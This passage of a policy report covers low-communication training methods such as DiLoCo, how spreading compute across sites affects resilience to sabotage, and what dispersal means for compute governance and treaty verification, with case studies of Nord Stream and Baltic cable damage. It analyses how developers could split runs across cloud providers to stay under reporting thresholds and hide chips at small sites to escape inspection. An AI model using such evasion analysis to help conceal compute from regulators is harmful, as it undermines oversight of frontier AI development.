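### Ten sites that all have to work

A synchronous training run, in which all the chips update together, can become less reliable when it is spread over several sites. Suppose each of ten sites has an independent 1% chance of an outage in any week. The chance that all ten keep working is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so a run that needs all of them stops in 9.6% of weeks. A run at a single site with the same risk would stop in 1% of weeks.

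A run that can continue without one site would work at about nine-tenths speed when one is out. Two or more sites would be out in only about 0.4% of weeks. If outages last the whole week, this run does 99% of its planned work in the long term, the same as a run on the single large site. The owner benefits because each outage usually stops only a small part of the work, which makes little difference in an outage of a few hours but a great deal after a fire that takes months to repair.

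The calculation assumes that outages at different sites are unrelated. A company that wants the full benefit therefore has to put its sites on separate grids, and even then a fault in software they share could stop them all at once.

Even a synchronous run does not have to wait months for a lost site. "Elastic" software can drop the failed chips, reorganize the rest and continue after a pause. Engineers could also restart the run by hand on the nine remaining sites. In a long outage, most of the protection comes from having chips at other sites, an intact checkpoint and working links between those sites.

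### Training with fewer exchanges

Synchronous training can work over long distances if the links are fast enough. Epoch AI designed a hypothetical run across 23 sites near existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. A signal would take about 24 milliseconds to cross the network, and sending the gradients for a model with 72 trillion parameters would take about 190 milliseconds more. These exchanges would add at most five days to a 100-day run. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of what it would cost to build the data centers.

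But every update would need all the sites to take part. Low-communication training loosens this dependence by letting sites work separately and exchange updates only occasionally. The method that most later work builds on comes from Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, short for "distributed low-communication." It has five steps:

1. Every site receives the same model and a different share of the training text.
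2. Each site trains its own copy in the ordinary way for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far every parameter has moved since the round began and sends out these changes.
4. The system averages the changes from all the sites.
5. It applies the average to the shared model in an "outer update," which also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. Every site then starts the next round from the result.

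Suppose a parameter starts a round at 1.00, and training moves it to 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at another. The average drop is 0.08, so simple averaging would set the shared value to 0.92. If earlier rounds also lowered the parameter, the outer update might push it slightly lower. The copies drift apart during each round, which never happens in synchronous training, and this can make the finished model worse.

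In the main 2023 experiment, eight copies of a model with 150 million parameters exchanged updates once every 500 steps. The finished model predicted text slightly better than one trained synchronously with the same data and computation, with a perplexity of 15.02 against 15.30 (lower is better). The copies started from a model already trained for 24,000 ordinary steps, but starting from scratch gave nearly the same result. Perplexity was 2.9% higher when the copies exchanged updates every 1,000 steps than when they did so every 50. The largest model in the paper had only 400 million parameters, so these results alone are weak evidence about frontier training.

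### How much data has to move

A model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 16 terabits, so sending a full set of updates one way over a link of one terabit per second takes 16 seconds. If a training step takes ten seconds, the link is too slow for the sites to exchange updates at every step. If they exchange updates every 100 steps, they compute for 1,000 seconds and then send for 16, which adds 1.6% to the training time.

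The basic method still needs a fast link, because all the data moves in one burst while the chips wait. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated training a model with 405 billion parameters. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, synchronous training, which exchanges updates at every step, needed a link of about 324 gigabits per second. Exchanging updates every 100 steps reduced this only to about 34 gigabits per second, roughly a tenth.

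*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) dealt with the bursts in three ways. Sites send one part of the model at a time, keep training while the data is on its way, and round each number they send to four bits. For a model with one billion parameters, trained on 250 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), these changes cut the data exchanged from 4,418 terabytes to 11. The low-communication model predicted text as well as the one that exchanged more data. On three tests of reasoning and general knowledge, it did slightly better on two and somewhat worse on the third. The experiment used only two copies of the model, which is the easiest case.

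If the trillion-parameter model's updates also used four bits per number and each site sent them at a steady rate over the 1,000 seconds, each site would need about four gigabits per second. Even Epoch AI's run would need only about 2.4 terabits per second if its sites exchanged full-size updates every 100 steps and spread the traffic evenly. That is about 1% of the capacity of the transatlantic MAREA cable.

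Low-communication training could therefore connect sites across an ocean through subsea cables, which the usual method of frontier training does not use. A cable break would still do little damage, because each site could keep training while its traffic moved to another route.

### What it costs in quality

Charles and colleagues tested whether the drift between copies gets worse as models grow. They trained models of many sizes with an exchange every 30 steps and compared their loss (another measure of how badly a model predicts text) with that of synchronously trained models.

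| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 0.7% worse | 2.0% worse | 3.9% worse |
| 550 million | 0.2% worse | 0.7% worse | 1.7% worse |
| 2.4 billion | 0.1% better | 0.3% worse | 1.1% worse |
| 10 billion | 0.2% better | 0.3% worse | Not reported |

The penalty shrinks as models get larger, which is encouraging for frontier training, but with four copies it stopped shrinking at about 2.4 billion parameters. It is unclear whether the penalty would fall further in a model a hundred times larger.

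Loss falls very slowly as models grow, so offsetting a 1.1% higher loss would take a model about 12% larger, according to Charles and colleagues' formula for synchronous training. Training that model on proportionately more text would take about a quarter more compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the same experiments to estimate that going from one copy to eight takes about 1.5 times the compute.

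If that estimate held at the frontier, a company that spread a 100-day run over eight sites would need about 150 days on the same chips. Few companies would accept a guaranteed 50-day delay to protect against an unlikely fire. They might accept it if no single site had enough power for the run they wanted.

More recent results suggest a smaller penalty. Researchers at Google trained a model with two billion parameters both synchronously and as eight separate copies. The eight-copy version scored slightly lower on text tests after a short run (54.4 against 55.1), but slightly higher after training on 50 times as much text (64.9 against 64.5). The longer run is more relevant because companies usually train models on far more text than the short run used. However, test scores are noisier than loss and could hide a small penalty.

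### Carrying on without a site

DiLoCo reduced the traffic between sites, but in its usual form the sites still waited for each other at every exchange, so one missing site could hold up the rest. Google researchers removed this dependence in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026).

The system divides the chips into groups called learners, each of which trains its own copy of the model without stopping. A central synchronizer collects one part of the model at a time from whichever learners are available. It needs only one learner to proceed, but it waits briefly for more if waiting won't delay training. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text, then sends the updated part back to all learners. A learner that has been unavailable for a long time copies the current model from another learner and rejoins.

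The researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so a chip failed roughly every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for elastic synchronous training. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the work, instead compares the 88% with 27%, the figure for synchronous training without elastic software.

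Even 58% may be too low for the usual method, elastic training. The researchers chose the failure rate arbitrarily, and it is almost six times the rate in Meta's Llama 3 run. At Meta's rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 212,000 do in the simulation. The published results for 150,000 and 300,000 chips suggest that elastic training would then do useful work about 85% of the time, and the new system about 97%. The improvement would still be valuable, but less than half as large as in the headline comparison.

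The team also trained a real model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of two to five gigabits per second, which existing internet connections between data centers can provide. Training was more than 20 times faster than synchronous training over the same kind of link. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call this comparison "somewhat contrived," because a company planning a large synchronous run would arrange much faster links in advance. The better evidence is that the distributed run went about as fast as one with all the learners in the same data center.

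These tests mostly imitate random chip failures. Losing a whole site for months is a different problem, and in some ways an easier one, because the system has to adjust only once. Douillard reports that training continued after the loss of entire learners. All the learners now depend on the synchronizer, but it runs on ordinary processors and needs far less equipment than a learner. The system still saves checkpoints in case too much fails at once.

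The larger uncertainty is scale. Training a model takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token of text, so the team's model, with five billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, took about 3 × 10²² calculations. A recent frontier run takes about 3,000 times as many. The published results do not show that the method works at that scale, though nothing in them suggests that it would break down.

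### What companies do now

Google has trained across several data centers since its first Gemini models. A comment on the forum post *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* quotes Google's technical report on Gemini Ultra as saying that the company's network was fast enough for synchronous training across multiple data centers. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that Google did not reveal how many sites it used or how far apart they were. Epoch AI suspects that Gemini 2.5 was trained in two to four buildings close together, perhaps all on one campus. Such a run could survive a fire in one building but might not survive the loss of the local power supply.

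Microsoft's linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are much further apart, roughly 700 miles according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, and Microsoft describes them as "a network of sites supporting that one job." TechInformed reports that OpenAI uses the network. Dylan Patel, the founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, told Transformer that Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion. He inferred that Microsoft and OpenAI had worked out how to train across data centers. In May 2025, Nvidia tested training a model of 340 billion parameters across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

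None of these accounts shows that a frontier run could continue without one of its sites. A company can link two campuses because neither has enough power for the whole run, and then it needs both. In that case, two linked sites could be more fragile than one, as in the ten-site example. The links also let a company move separate jobs between campuses, which is easier than splitting a single job. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the company's network partly as a way to move jobs like this.

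Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses for as long as they can get enough power. It expects them to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to combine several sites for runs that need more than ten gigawatts. Companies will therefore probably spread training across sites to get enough power before they do so to protect against sabotage.

Some kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, are much easier to spread across sites. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Sites can generate attempts with a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date, so they do not have to keep pace with each other. Prime Intellect, a company that pools chips over the internet, trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way with more than 800 machines or groups of machines. Generating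 the attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model. If frontier companies spend a growing share of their compute on such work, losing a site will increasingly slow a run instead of stopping it.

In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest models trained over the public internet had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest frontier models. These projects were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, but Epoch AI did not expect them to catch up this decade. Their progress matters more for regulation than for protecting the large companies, which can afford dedicated links.

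### How much a rival could still delay

Suppose a company plans a 100-day training run on ten equal sites, and the run can continue on the sites that survive. If the company loses one site on the first day and cannot replace it, the run takes 111 days. If it loses five, the run takes 200 days. A rival would have to disable seven of the ten to delay the run by at least six months, which is Delaney's threshold. If all the chips were on one campus, disabling that campus could be enough to cause that delay.

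Seven such losses could not pass for accidents, so deniable physical sabotage would have very little effect on a frontier run that can continue after losing sites. A determined rival might then turn to an open attack, as *Against racing to AGI* warns.

Spreading a training run across many sites gives less protection against other threats. With DiLoCo, every site holds a complete copy of the unfinished model, so a spy has more places to steal it from. Faulty numbers from one site can also spread to the others, because the averaging mixes each site's changes into the shared model. Having more sites does not help engineers notice a bad update, though once they do, they can discard it and return to a checkpoint, as they would on a single campus.

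### Keeping a service running

Inference does not need any of these training methods, because each site can answer users independently. But if one site fails, the others need enough spare chips to take over its work, and how many depends on the number of sites. Two equal sites can each use at most 50% of their chips, while ten can each use up to 90%. If all ten were running at 95% and one failed, the other nine would need almost 106% of their capacity, so about one request in 20 would have to wait or fail. The shortage of AI compute pushes companies to keep fewer chips spare.

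A company that also trains models has another reserve, because it can pause training and use the training chips to serve customers, provided they suit the work. Suppose it uses six of its ten sites for customers and four for training. If it loses two of the six and replaces them with two training sites, its next model would take twice as long to train, even though nothing had happened to the training sites.

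If a company serves customers from many sites but trains on one campus, losing that campus could stop work on its next model, even though users might notice nothing for months. A government that wants hospitals and banks to keep their AI services should therefore ask about spare inference capacity, while one worried about falling behind in an AI race needs to know whether the largest training runs can continue without their biggest site.

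## What protecting compute does to efforts to regulate it

A company that spreads its chips over ten sites is harder to cripple than one with a single campus, but regulators then have ten sites to check. Hiding or fortifying data centers creates similar conflicts, because many plans for regulating AI rely on governments being able to find and count chips. Advocates call this approach compute governance, which means regulating AI by tracking, limiting or setting conditions on access to compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for it.

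### Why regulators look at compute

Developers make AI models from data, algorithms and compute. Anyone who has the data, the algorithms or a finished model can copy them and send them across a border. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute easier to regulate. These properties also help someone who wants to damage it.

| Property of compute | Use to a regulator | Use to an attacker |
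|---|---|---|
| Detectable: a large cluster needs a big building and a lot of power | Shows who could train a frontier model | Shows where the model's developer is exposed |
| Excludable: an owner can keep people from using chips | Can cut off a developer who breaks the rules | Can cut off a developer by destroying the chips |
| Quantifiable: people can count chips and calculations | Can set limits and check them | Can estimate how far a loss would set a rival back |
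| Few suppliers | Can reach most chips through a handful of companies | Knows that replacements will be slow to arrive |

According to 2024 figures, TSMC in Taiwan made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data center GPUs.

Measures that protect compute from sabotage only partly shield it from regulation, because a regulator works through the owner. A court can still order a company's managers to stop a training run that could survive the loss of three sites. Protection against damage therefore does little to weaken a government's control over a law-abiding company on its own territory. It interferes with regulation mostly when the owner has something to hide, or when the regulator is a foreign government whose orders the owner can ignore.

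### Where to draw the line

A regulator that finds a data center still does not know what its chips are doing. Many developers rent their chips, so Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check who their customers are and report very large jobs. The government then has to decide how large a job must be before companies must report it.

Most laws that address this use a training-compute threshold, a number of calculations above which a model's developer has extra duties. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 and California's SB 53 sets one at 10^26. Before training starts, developers can estimate the number from the size of the model and the amount of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^25 calculations, which is over the European threshold and just under the Californian one. Regulators use the threshold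 as a stand-in for how dangerous a model could be, which nobody can measure until the model exists.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, but a rule that starts at 10^26 calculations would not cover them.

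Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish said the 10^26 FLOPs threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, outside regulation. Anthropic had supported that threshold in California as a starting point, but since June it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. The company expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most of its competitors because it believes it trains models more efficiently.

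A tenfold cut in the compute threshold would help only temporarily. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, models as capable as today's will fall below the new threshold in a little over three years. If the compute needed falls to a sixth each year, they will do so in about 15 months. McCandlish also wants rules to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Those are better measures of danger, but a foreign inspector would find them much harder to check than the number of chips.

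Kaplan's disclosure also affects what inspectors have to look for. An Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its top speed, which is typical in training, does about 3.5 × 10^21 calculations in 100 days. Finishing a run of 10^26 calculations in that time would take about 29,000 H100s, drawing perhaps 45 megawatts. That is about a twentieth of the power of Colossus 2, which could finish the same run in under three days. Inspectors who watched only the giant campuses would miss smaller sites that could still produce a frontier model.

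*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covered most Claude models but not necessarily the strongest. He guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 calculations and that newer methods might achieve the same result with 10^26. If those guesses are right, a secret project would still need tens of thousands of chips to match Fable 5, though the number needed is falling.

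### Many sites and missing chips

Low-communication training can help a developer stay under a threshold by splitting a run among several cloud companies, so that each sees only a modest job. *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, by Jakub Kryś, Yashvardhan Sharma and Janet Egan, calls this "compute structuring." The companies might notice the connection if they compared records of where each job sends data, but they have no regular way of doing this. There may also be little traffic to notice, since the sites that trained INTELLECT-1, an earlier Prime Intellect model, synchronized once every 38 minutes.

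Companies that want to find enough power or survive the loss of a site are therefore improving methods that also make training runs easier to hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, regulators could lose the ability to detect frontier runs by physical means within a decade. It says the strongest skeptical position comes from a scholar named Mueller (not RAND's Karl Mueller), who holds that AI compute is "just distributed computing." On this view, governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic at best.

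That objection is too strong for frontier training, which still depends on specialized chips. Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication training methods change where the chips can be but not how many a developer needs, so export controls still work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking chips instead of looking for data centers. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, and inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to the building where it ends up. Each country would keep a register of chips and their locations, and inspectors would check a random sample in person.

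Sampling works well even for a huge stock of chips. If an owner has secretly moved 5% of the registered chips, inspectors who check 59 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The sample size is the same whether the chips are on one campus or ten, although inspectors have to travel more to check ten.

A register cannot reveal chips that nobody declared. Of the 20.2 million chips produced, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It expects that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. This only weakly limits the size of a secret project, since a million H100s would nearly equal Colossus 2. According to the paper, a facility equivalent to 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal, but a hidden one of that size cannot be ruled out.

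Inspectors therefore also need ways to search for hidden chips. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) studies chips hidden at sites that already use a lot of electricity. It estimates that fewer than a thousand sites could take 2,000 chips without a conspicuous rise in power use, while about 235,000 could take 16. But an evader who hides chips in such small groups needs many sites, and each one adds to the risk of getting caught. If 130 of the 235,000 sites held hidden chips, fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

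The reasoning is simple. If *h* of *N* sites hide chips, the chance that *n* random inspections all miss them is about

(1 − *h*/*N*)^*n*

Dispersing compute across many sites protects it well against missiles but makes it harder to keep secret. With 130 hidden sites among 235,000, the chance that inspectors miss all of them falls to 5% after roughly 5,400 inspections, so the estimate fits a search lasting about two years. With only one hidden site, inspectors would have to visit 95% of the 235,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

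Two years may be too slow, though. If the hidden chips were H100s and lost no efficiency by working apart, 130 groups of 16 could complete 10^25 calculations in about 140 days. At 3,000 inspections a year, the chance of catching them in that time is a little under half. But the groups would probably lose a lot of efficiency and take longer, since published experiments with low-communication training mostly use eight copies of a model or fewer. Random inspection also requires a government to let foreigners into thousands of ordinary industrial sites, which may be a bigger obstacle than the odds of detection.

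Some proposals would avoid the search by concentrating the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would use sales records to find chips and move them to monitored facilities. Inspectors would have fewer places to visit, but one fire or attack could destroy much more. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) discusses another proposal, which would register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a threshold far below the power of one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. Owners could keep their chips spread out, but inspectors would have many more clusters to check.

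### Who gets to see the list

In October 2023, an American executive order told companies to report the location and total computing power of their large clusters to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A list like this would help inspectors, but also any attacker who obtained it.

Within one country, sharing the list only with the regulator solves much of the problem, provided the regulator can keep it safe. Satellites can see the biggest campuses anyway, but confidentiality helps hide smaller sites, and details of what each site does, from extremists.

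Confidentiality is much harder to maintain between rivals, because the inspectors would work for the government the owner fears most. An American list of computing sites that reassured China would also help China locate the sites. States could reduce what they disclose in several ways.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every job their chips run but publish only the total compute used for each kind of work. They concede the basic version is too easy to cheat, but think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. The totals would show whether a company was putting less compute into making its models more capable, without identifying any data center. Someone would still have to see the detailed records, and the US and Chinese governments would have to agree on who that should be.

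A server could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. At the speed of signals in fiber, a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be at most 200 kilometers of cable away. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer. The check could confirm that a chip was still in a certain region without revealing which building it was in.

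The weakness is the secret code that identifies each chip, because anyone who extracts it can make another chip respond in the first one's place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that existing chips are probably not secure enough against a capable state and that more secure ones would take at least two years.

Finally, a government could convert each entry on its list into a short code from which nobody could work out the location, and give its rival only the codes. When inspectors picked an entry, the government would reveal it, and they could check it against the code to confirm that nobody had changed it. The rival would learn the locations of only the sites it inspected, though after years of inspections it would know many of them.

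### When protection looks like concealment

A government that sees its rival building an underground data center cannot easily tell whether the owner is worried about bombs or about inspectors. Sastry and colleagues mention that a determined state could build underground to avoid detection by satellites, probably at a much higher cost. That extra cost is a useful clue to the owner's motive. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater data center would make sense only if its operator mainly wanted to conceal it. Cost is a weaker clue for underground sites, which the paper considers much easier to maintain. Backup generators and spare chips have obvious commercial uses and should cause much less alarm.

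The owner of a fortified site can answer the suspicion by declaring the site and letting inspectors in, since protection against drones doesn't prevent inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) examines other checks that don't require the building to be vulnerable to attack, including sensors that measure chip activity and whistleblower programs.

This answer works only as long as the owner cooperates. A state could admit inspectors for years, then expel them and start a forbidden run in a data center too well protected for its rivals to sabotage or destroy. Some proposals depend on rivals being able to do so. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a moratorium and wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike," as David Abecassis notes in an essay for MIRI. MAIM likewise uses the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections.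 Hardening data centers weakens this kind of enforcement even when the owner has hidden nothing.

Controlling the supply of chips can still help enforce regulation, because it works even when data centers are well protected. A country that expelled inspectors could keep its existing chips but would stop receiving new ones, so it would soon fall behind. This would be too slow to stop a training run that needed only a few more weeks, and it would work only against a country that could not make enough chips of its own.

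### What India and Pakistan agreed

India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of sensitive sites through decades of hostility. In the 1980s, Pakistan feared that India would bomb its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. On December 31, 1988, the two countries signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations. It covers reactors, fuel plants, enrichment plants and stores of radioactive material. It prohibits direct attacks, indirect action and encouraging others to attack.

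Each January 1, the two governments tell each other where these installations are. *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes officials handing over the lists simultaneously in Islamabad and New Delhi. The 2026 exchange was the 35th in a row, according to *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (Rediff, 2026). The governments don't publish the lists, and the agreement provides for no inspections.

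When the two countries fought in May 2025, India struck air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute findings reported in Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026). Both sides took steps to avoid escalation. In August 2026, India's former defense chief, General Anil Chauhan, said that an Indian drone searching for radars might have accidentally hit the Kirana Hills nuclear facility. He denied any deliberate strike, according to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026). Because the lists are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether Kirana Hills was on one. The agreement did not prevent this kind of doubt but survived it, and the governments exchanged lists again seven months after the fighting.

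The United States and China could easily copy the procedure, because a yearly list takes little effort, requires little trust and gives officials a regular reason to talk. The ban on indirect action would be well suited to ambiguous sabotage, but a pledge cannot help anyone find out who caused a fire.

States would have less reason to spare data centers than nuclear plants. Damage to a reactor can spread radiation over civilians and across borders, whereas damage to a data center mostly hurts its owner and customers. Even that danger does not always protect nuclear plants. VCDNP's *Mitigating the Threat of Attacks on Nuclear Facilities* (2025) describes how shelling around Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant threatened its outside power and cooling water. A pact on data centers would also have to cover the power and water they depend on, and some of that infrastructure serves whole cities.

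Data centers also change faster than nuclear plants. If compute doubles every nine months and most new chips go to new sites, a list made one January would cover only about 40% of compute by the next. A list updated every three months would still cover about 79% just before each update. Private companies own most American data centers, including some in other countries, and the armed forces share some sites with civilian customers. Negotiators would have to decide whether a site would lose its protection if the military used it.

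The 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan protected their nuclear programs from attack but did not limit them, and both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence would want to stop the project itself, so it would not willingly promise to leave it alone. A pledge not to attack AI projects therefore fits Mazarr's plan for mutual restraint much better than it fits MAIM.

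A list used only to protect sites also doesn't have to be complete, since a country that leaves one out mainly gives up that site's protection. Omissions matter more for AI regulation because the missing site could be the dangerous one. Negotiators could give owners a reason to declare their data centers by protecting only those that a country had listed and opened to inspection. States that believe in deterrence could still threaten any unlisted ones they found.

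## How governments respond to damage they cannot attribute

There is no public case of a government losing a large AI cluster without knowing why. The nearest evidence comes from northern Europe, where governments have spent four years dealing with damage to pipelines and cables that they could not confidently attribute to anyone. They have mostly investigated, sent patrols and issued warnings, rather than giving way, as supporters of MAIM would hope, or retaliating against the most likely suspect, as critics would fear.

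### Nord Stream

On September 26, 2022, explosions near the Danish island of Bornholm wrecked three of the four Nord Stream gas pipelines between Russia and Germany. The damage was clearly deliberate, but it was unclear who had ordered it. Several Western countries at first blamed Russia, and Russia accused American and British intelligence agencies, according to the Associated Press article *Former Ukrainian officer goes on trial over Nord Stream gas pipeline blasts* (2026).

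Both accusations may have been wrong. In October 2026 a court in Hamburg began trying Serhii Kuznietsov, a former Ukrainian army officer whom prosecutors accuse of leading the operation behind the 2022 explosions. Prosecutors allege in the indictment that Ukrainian state agencies commissioned it, according to Meduza's *Germany has stood by Ukraine throughout Russia’s invasion* (2026). Ukraine denies any role, and Kuznietsov's lawyers say he was in Ukraine at the time. A verdict could take years. If the prosecutors are right, a Western government that had punished Russia for the explosions would have punished the wrong state.

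It was reasonable to suspect Russia, which had invaded Ukraine seven months earlier and had just cut off gas to Germany. But in the first days a government has little to go on except motive and past behavior, and these tend to point to whichever state it already distrusts. Prosecutors say the sabotage was meant to deny Russia gas revenue for its war, so Ukraine had a motive too.

Sweden, Denmark and Germany each investigated the Nord Stream rupture. Sweden turned down a joint team because it would have had to share information tied to its national security, Global News reported. Denmark also declined, according to German television reports cited by Euronews (2022). In February 2024, Sweden closed its case for lack of jurisdiction and gave its findings to Germany (JURIST, *Sweden drops investigation into Nord Stream rupture due to lack of jurisdiction*, 2024). Denmark then closed its case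 too, concluding that "there was deliberate sabotage" but not enough grounds for a criminal case in Denmark, according to The Press and Journal. In November 2026, a Danish lawmaker still had no answer on whether Denmark had passed evidence to Germany, according to *Nord Stream on Trial* (Teige, 2026).

German prosecutors have issued seven arrest warrants, but a court in Warsaw refused to extradite one suspect because it saw too little evidence linking him to the attack. Croatia detained him a year later. In Hamburg, Kuznietsov's lawyers argued that Ukrainian secrecy law forbids him to speak in his own defense and that the court therefore cannot convict him. The judges refused to end the trial on that ground, according to Associated Press' *German court rejects bid to end Ukrainian ex-officer's trial* (2026). As the dispute illustrates, a state under suspicion often controls the best evidence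 of its own involvement.

The slow inquiry has also been convenient for Germany. According to Meduza, Clemens Fischer, an expert on international law, told German television that a finding of Ukrainian government involvement would make it very hard for Germany to keep backing Kyiv without conditions. The German government declines to comment while the case is in court. Critics of MAIM see doubt about who sponsored an attack as a source of danger, but here it has so far let Germany avoid a break with a country it wants to help. A government might be less patient if the suspect were a rival.

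Russia's response was also restrained. It accused two nuclear powers of involvement in blowing up its pipelines, then asked the UN Security Council for an inquiry. This is only modest evidence of stability, because Russia may have made the accusation for propaganda, in which case it had no reason to act on it.

### Patrols in the Baltic

NATO began Baltic Sentry, an operation to watch over subsea infrastructure, in January 2025, a few weeks after the Eagle S cut cables in the Baltic. Britain leads a similar effort called Nordic Warden. Patrols are a suitable response to unexplained damage because a government can order them without deciding who was responsible. A nearby warship may deter a saboteur and can also warn a careless crew.

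In June 2026 a NATO naval spokesman, Tim Pietrak, said that the alliance had cut its response time to suspicious incidents from 17 hours to one, and that it had recorded no significant deliberate sabotage of critical undersea infrastructure in the Baltic between January 2025 and January 2026, according to European Pravda's *У НАТО кажуть про різке скорочення часу реакції на інциденти* (2026). The ship Fitburg broke two cables on the last day of 2025, and less than five months after Pietrak spoke, a Finnish court found that its captain and boatswain had broken them intentionally. NATO's count was therefore wrong, unless breaking two cables does not qualify as significant sabotage or the verdict is overturned on appeal.

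It is hard to tell whether the patrols prevent damage. Known cases in the Baltic involved eight cables from October 2023 through the end of 2024 and three in 2025, but the Eagle S alone accounts for five of the eight. Windward counts ships that drift slowly near subsea infrastructure, which is legal but could be a way to map it. MarineLink reported that the number of these ships fell 5% in the Baltic in 2025, to 526, and rose 52% in the North Sea, to 13,079. Patrols may have discouraged such ships in the Baltic, but the decline there amounts to fewer than 30 vessels.

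The patrols are more clearly useful for gathering evidence. Investigators who arrive within an hour can see whether an anchor is down and hear how the crew explains it, and such evidence helped convict the Fitburg's officers. Governments evidently think the operation is worth expanding. In October 2026 the United States announced it would send nearly 50 Marines to take part alongside Finnish forces, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. deploys Marines to the Baltic Sea* (2026).

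This record fits poorly with MAIM, which needs the victims of sabotage to reconsider what they are doing and to leave their projects exposed. After Nord Stream and the cable breaks, NATO countries did more to protect their infrastructure, and Germany continued to support Ukraine. Most of the cable breaks may have been accidents rather than warnings, but the governments that suspected a warning from Moscow responded by making further sabotage harder.

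### The warning over Svalbard

In the spring of 2026, Russian submersibles near the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard rehearsed using a weapon meant to disable cables without leaving a trace, two Western officials told Reuters. The submersibles belonged to GUGI, Russia's directorate for deep-sea research. British, Norwegian and American forces tracked and confronted the Russian vessels, which left before finishing the exercise and damaged no cables.

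Meanwhile, British and Norwegian officials took their findings to Moscow, hoping Russia might hesitate to use the weapon if it knew they were aware of it. In April the two governments announced that they had uncovered a covert Russian operation, but the public did not learn about the weapon or the American role until September. Norway's defense minister said that any attempt on the country's critical infrastructure would be "detected and met with consequences," but did not specify the consequences. The Kremlin denies carrying out sabotage in NATO countries.

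A weapon that leaves no trace protects its user only if the victim has other plausible suspects. If a cable in those waters now fails for no visible reason, Britain and Norway will immediately suspect Russia, and Russia knows this. The warning therefore made the weapon less deniable before anyone had used it. The warning also fits what Carson describes in *Secret Wars*, because the two sides could discuss the exercise before the public knew much about it.

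The drawback of the warning is that Russia may now get the blame for an accident. A dragged anchor or a landslide on the seabed could look like an attack with the weapon, and damaging a cable would be an obvious way for another state to cause trouble between Russia and NATO. It is also too early to credit the warning with preventing anything, because the officials said Russia was rehearsing for a conflict with NATO, and no such conflict has occurred.

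### Stability or small losses

| Case | What the victims lost | Visible response |
|---|---|---|
| Nord Stream, 2022 | Three pipelines that were delivering no gas | National investigations, one trial so far |
| Eagle S, 2024 | Four data cables, and a power cable for about six months | Boarding, prosecution, Baltic Sentry |
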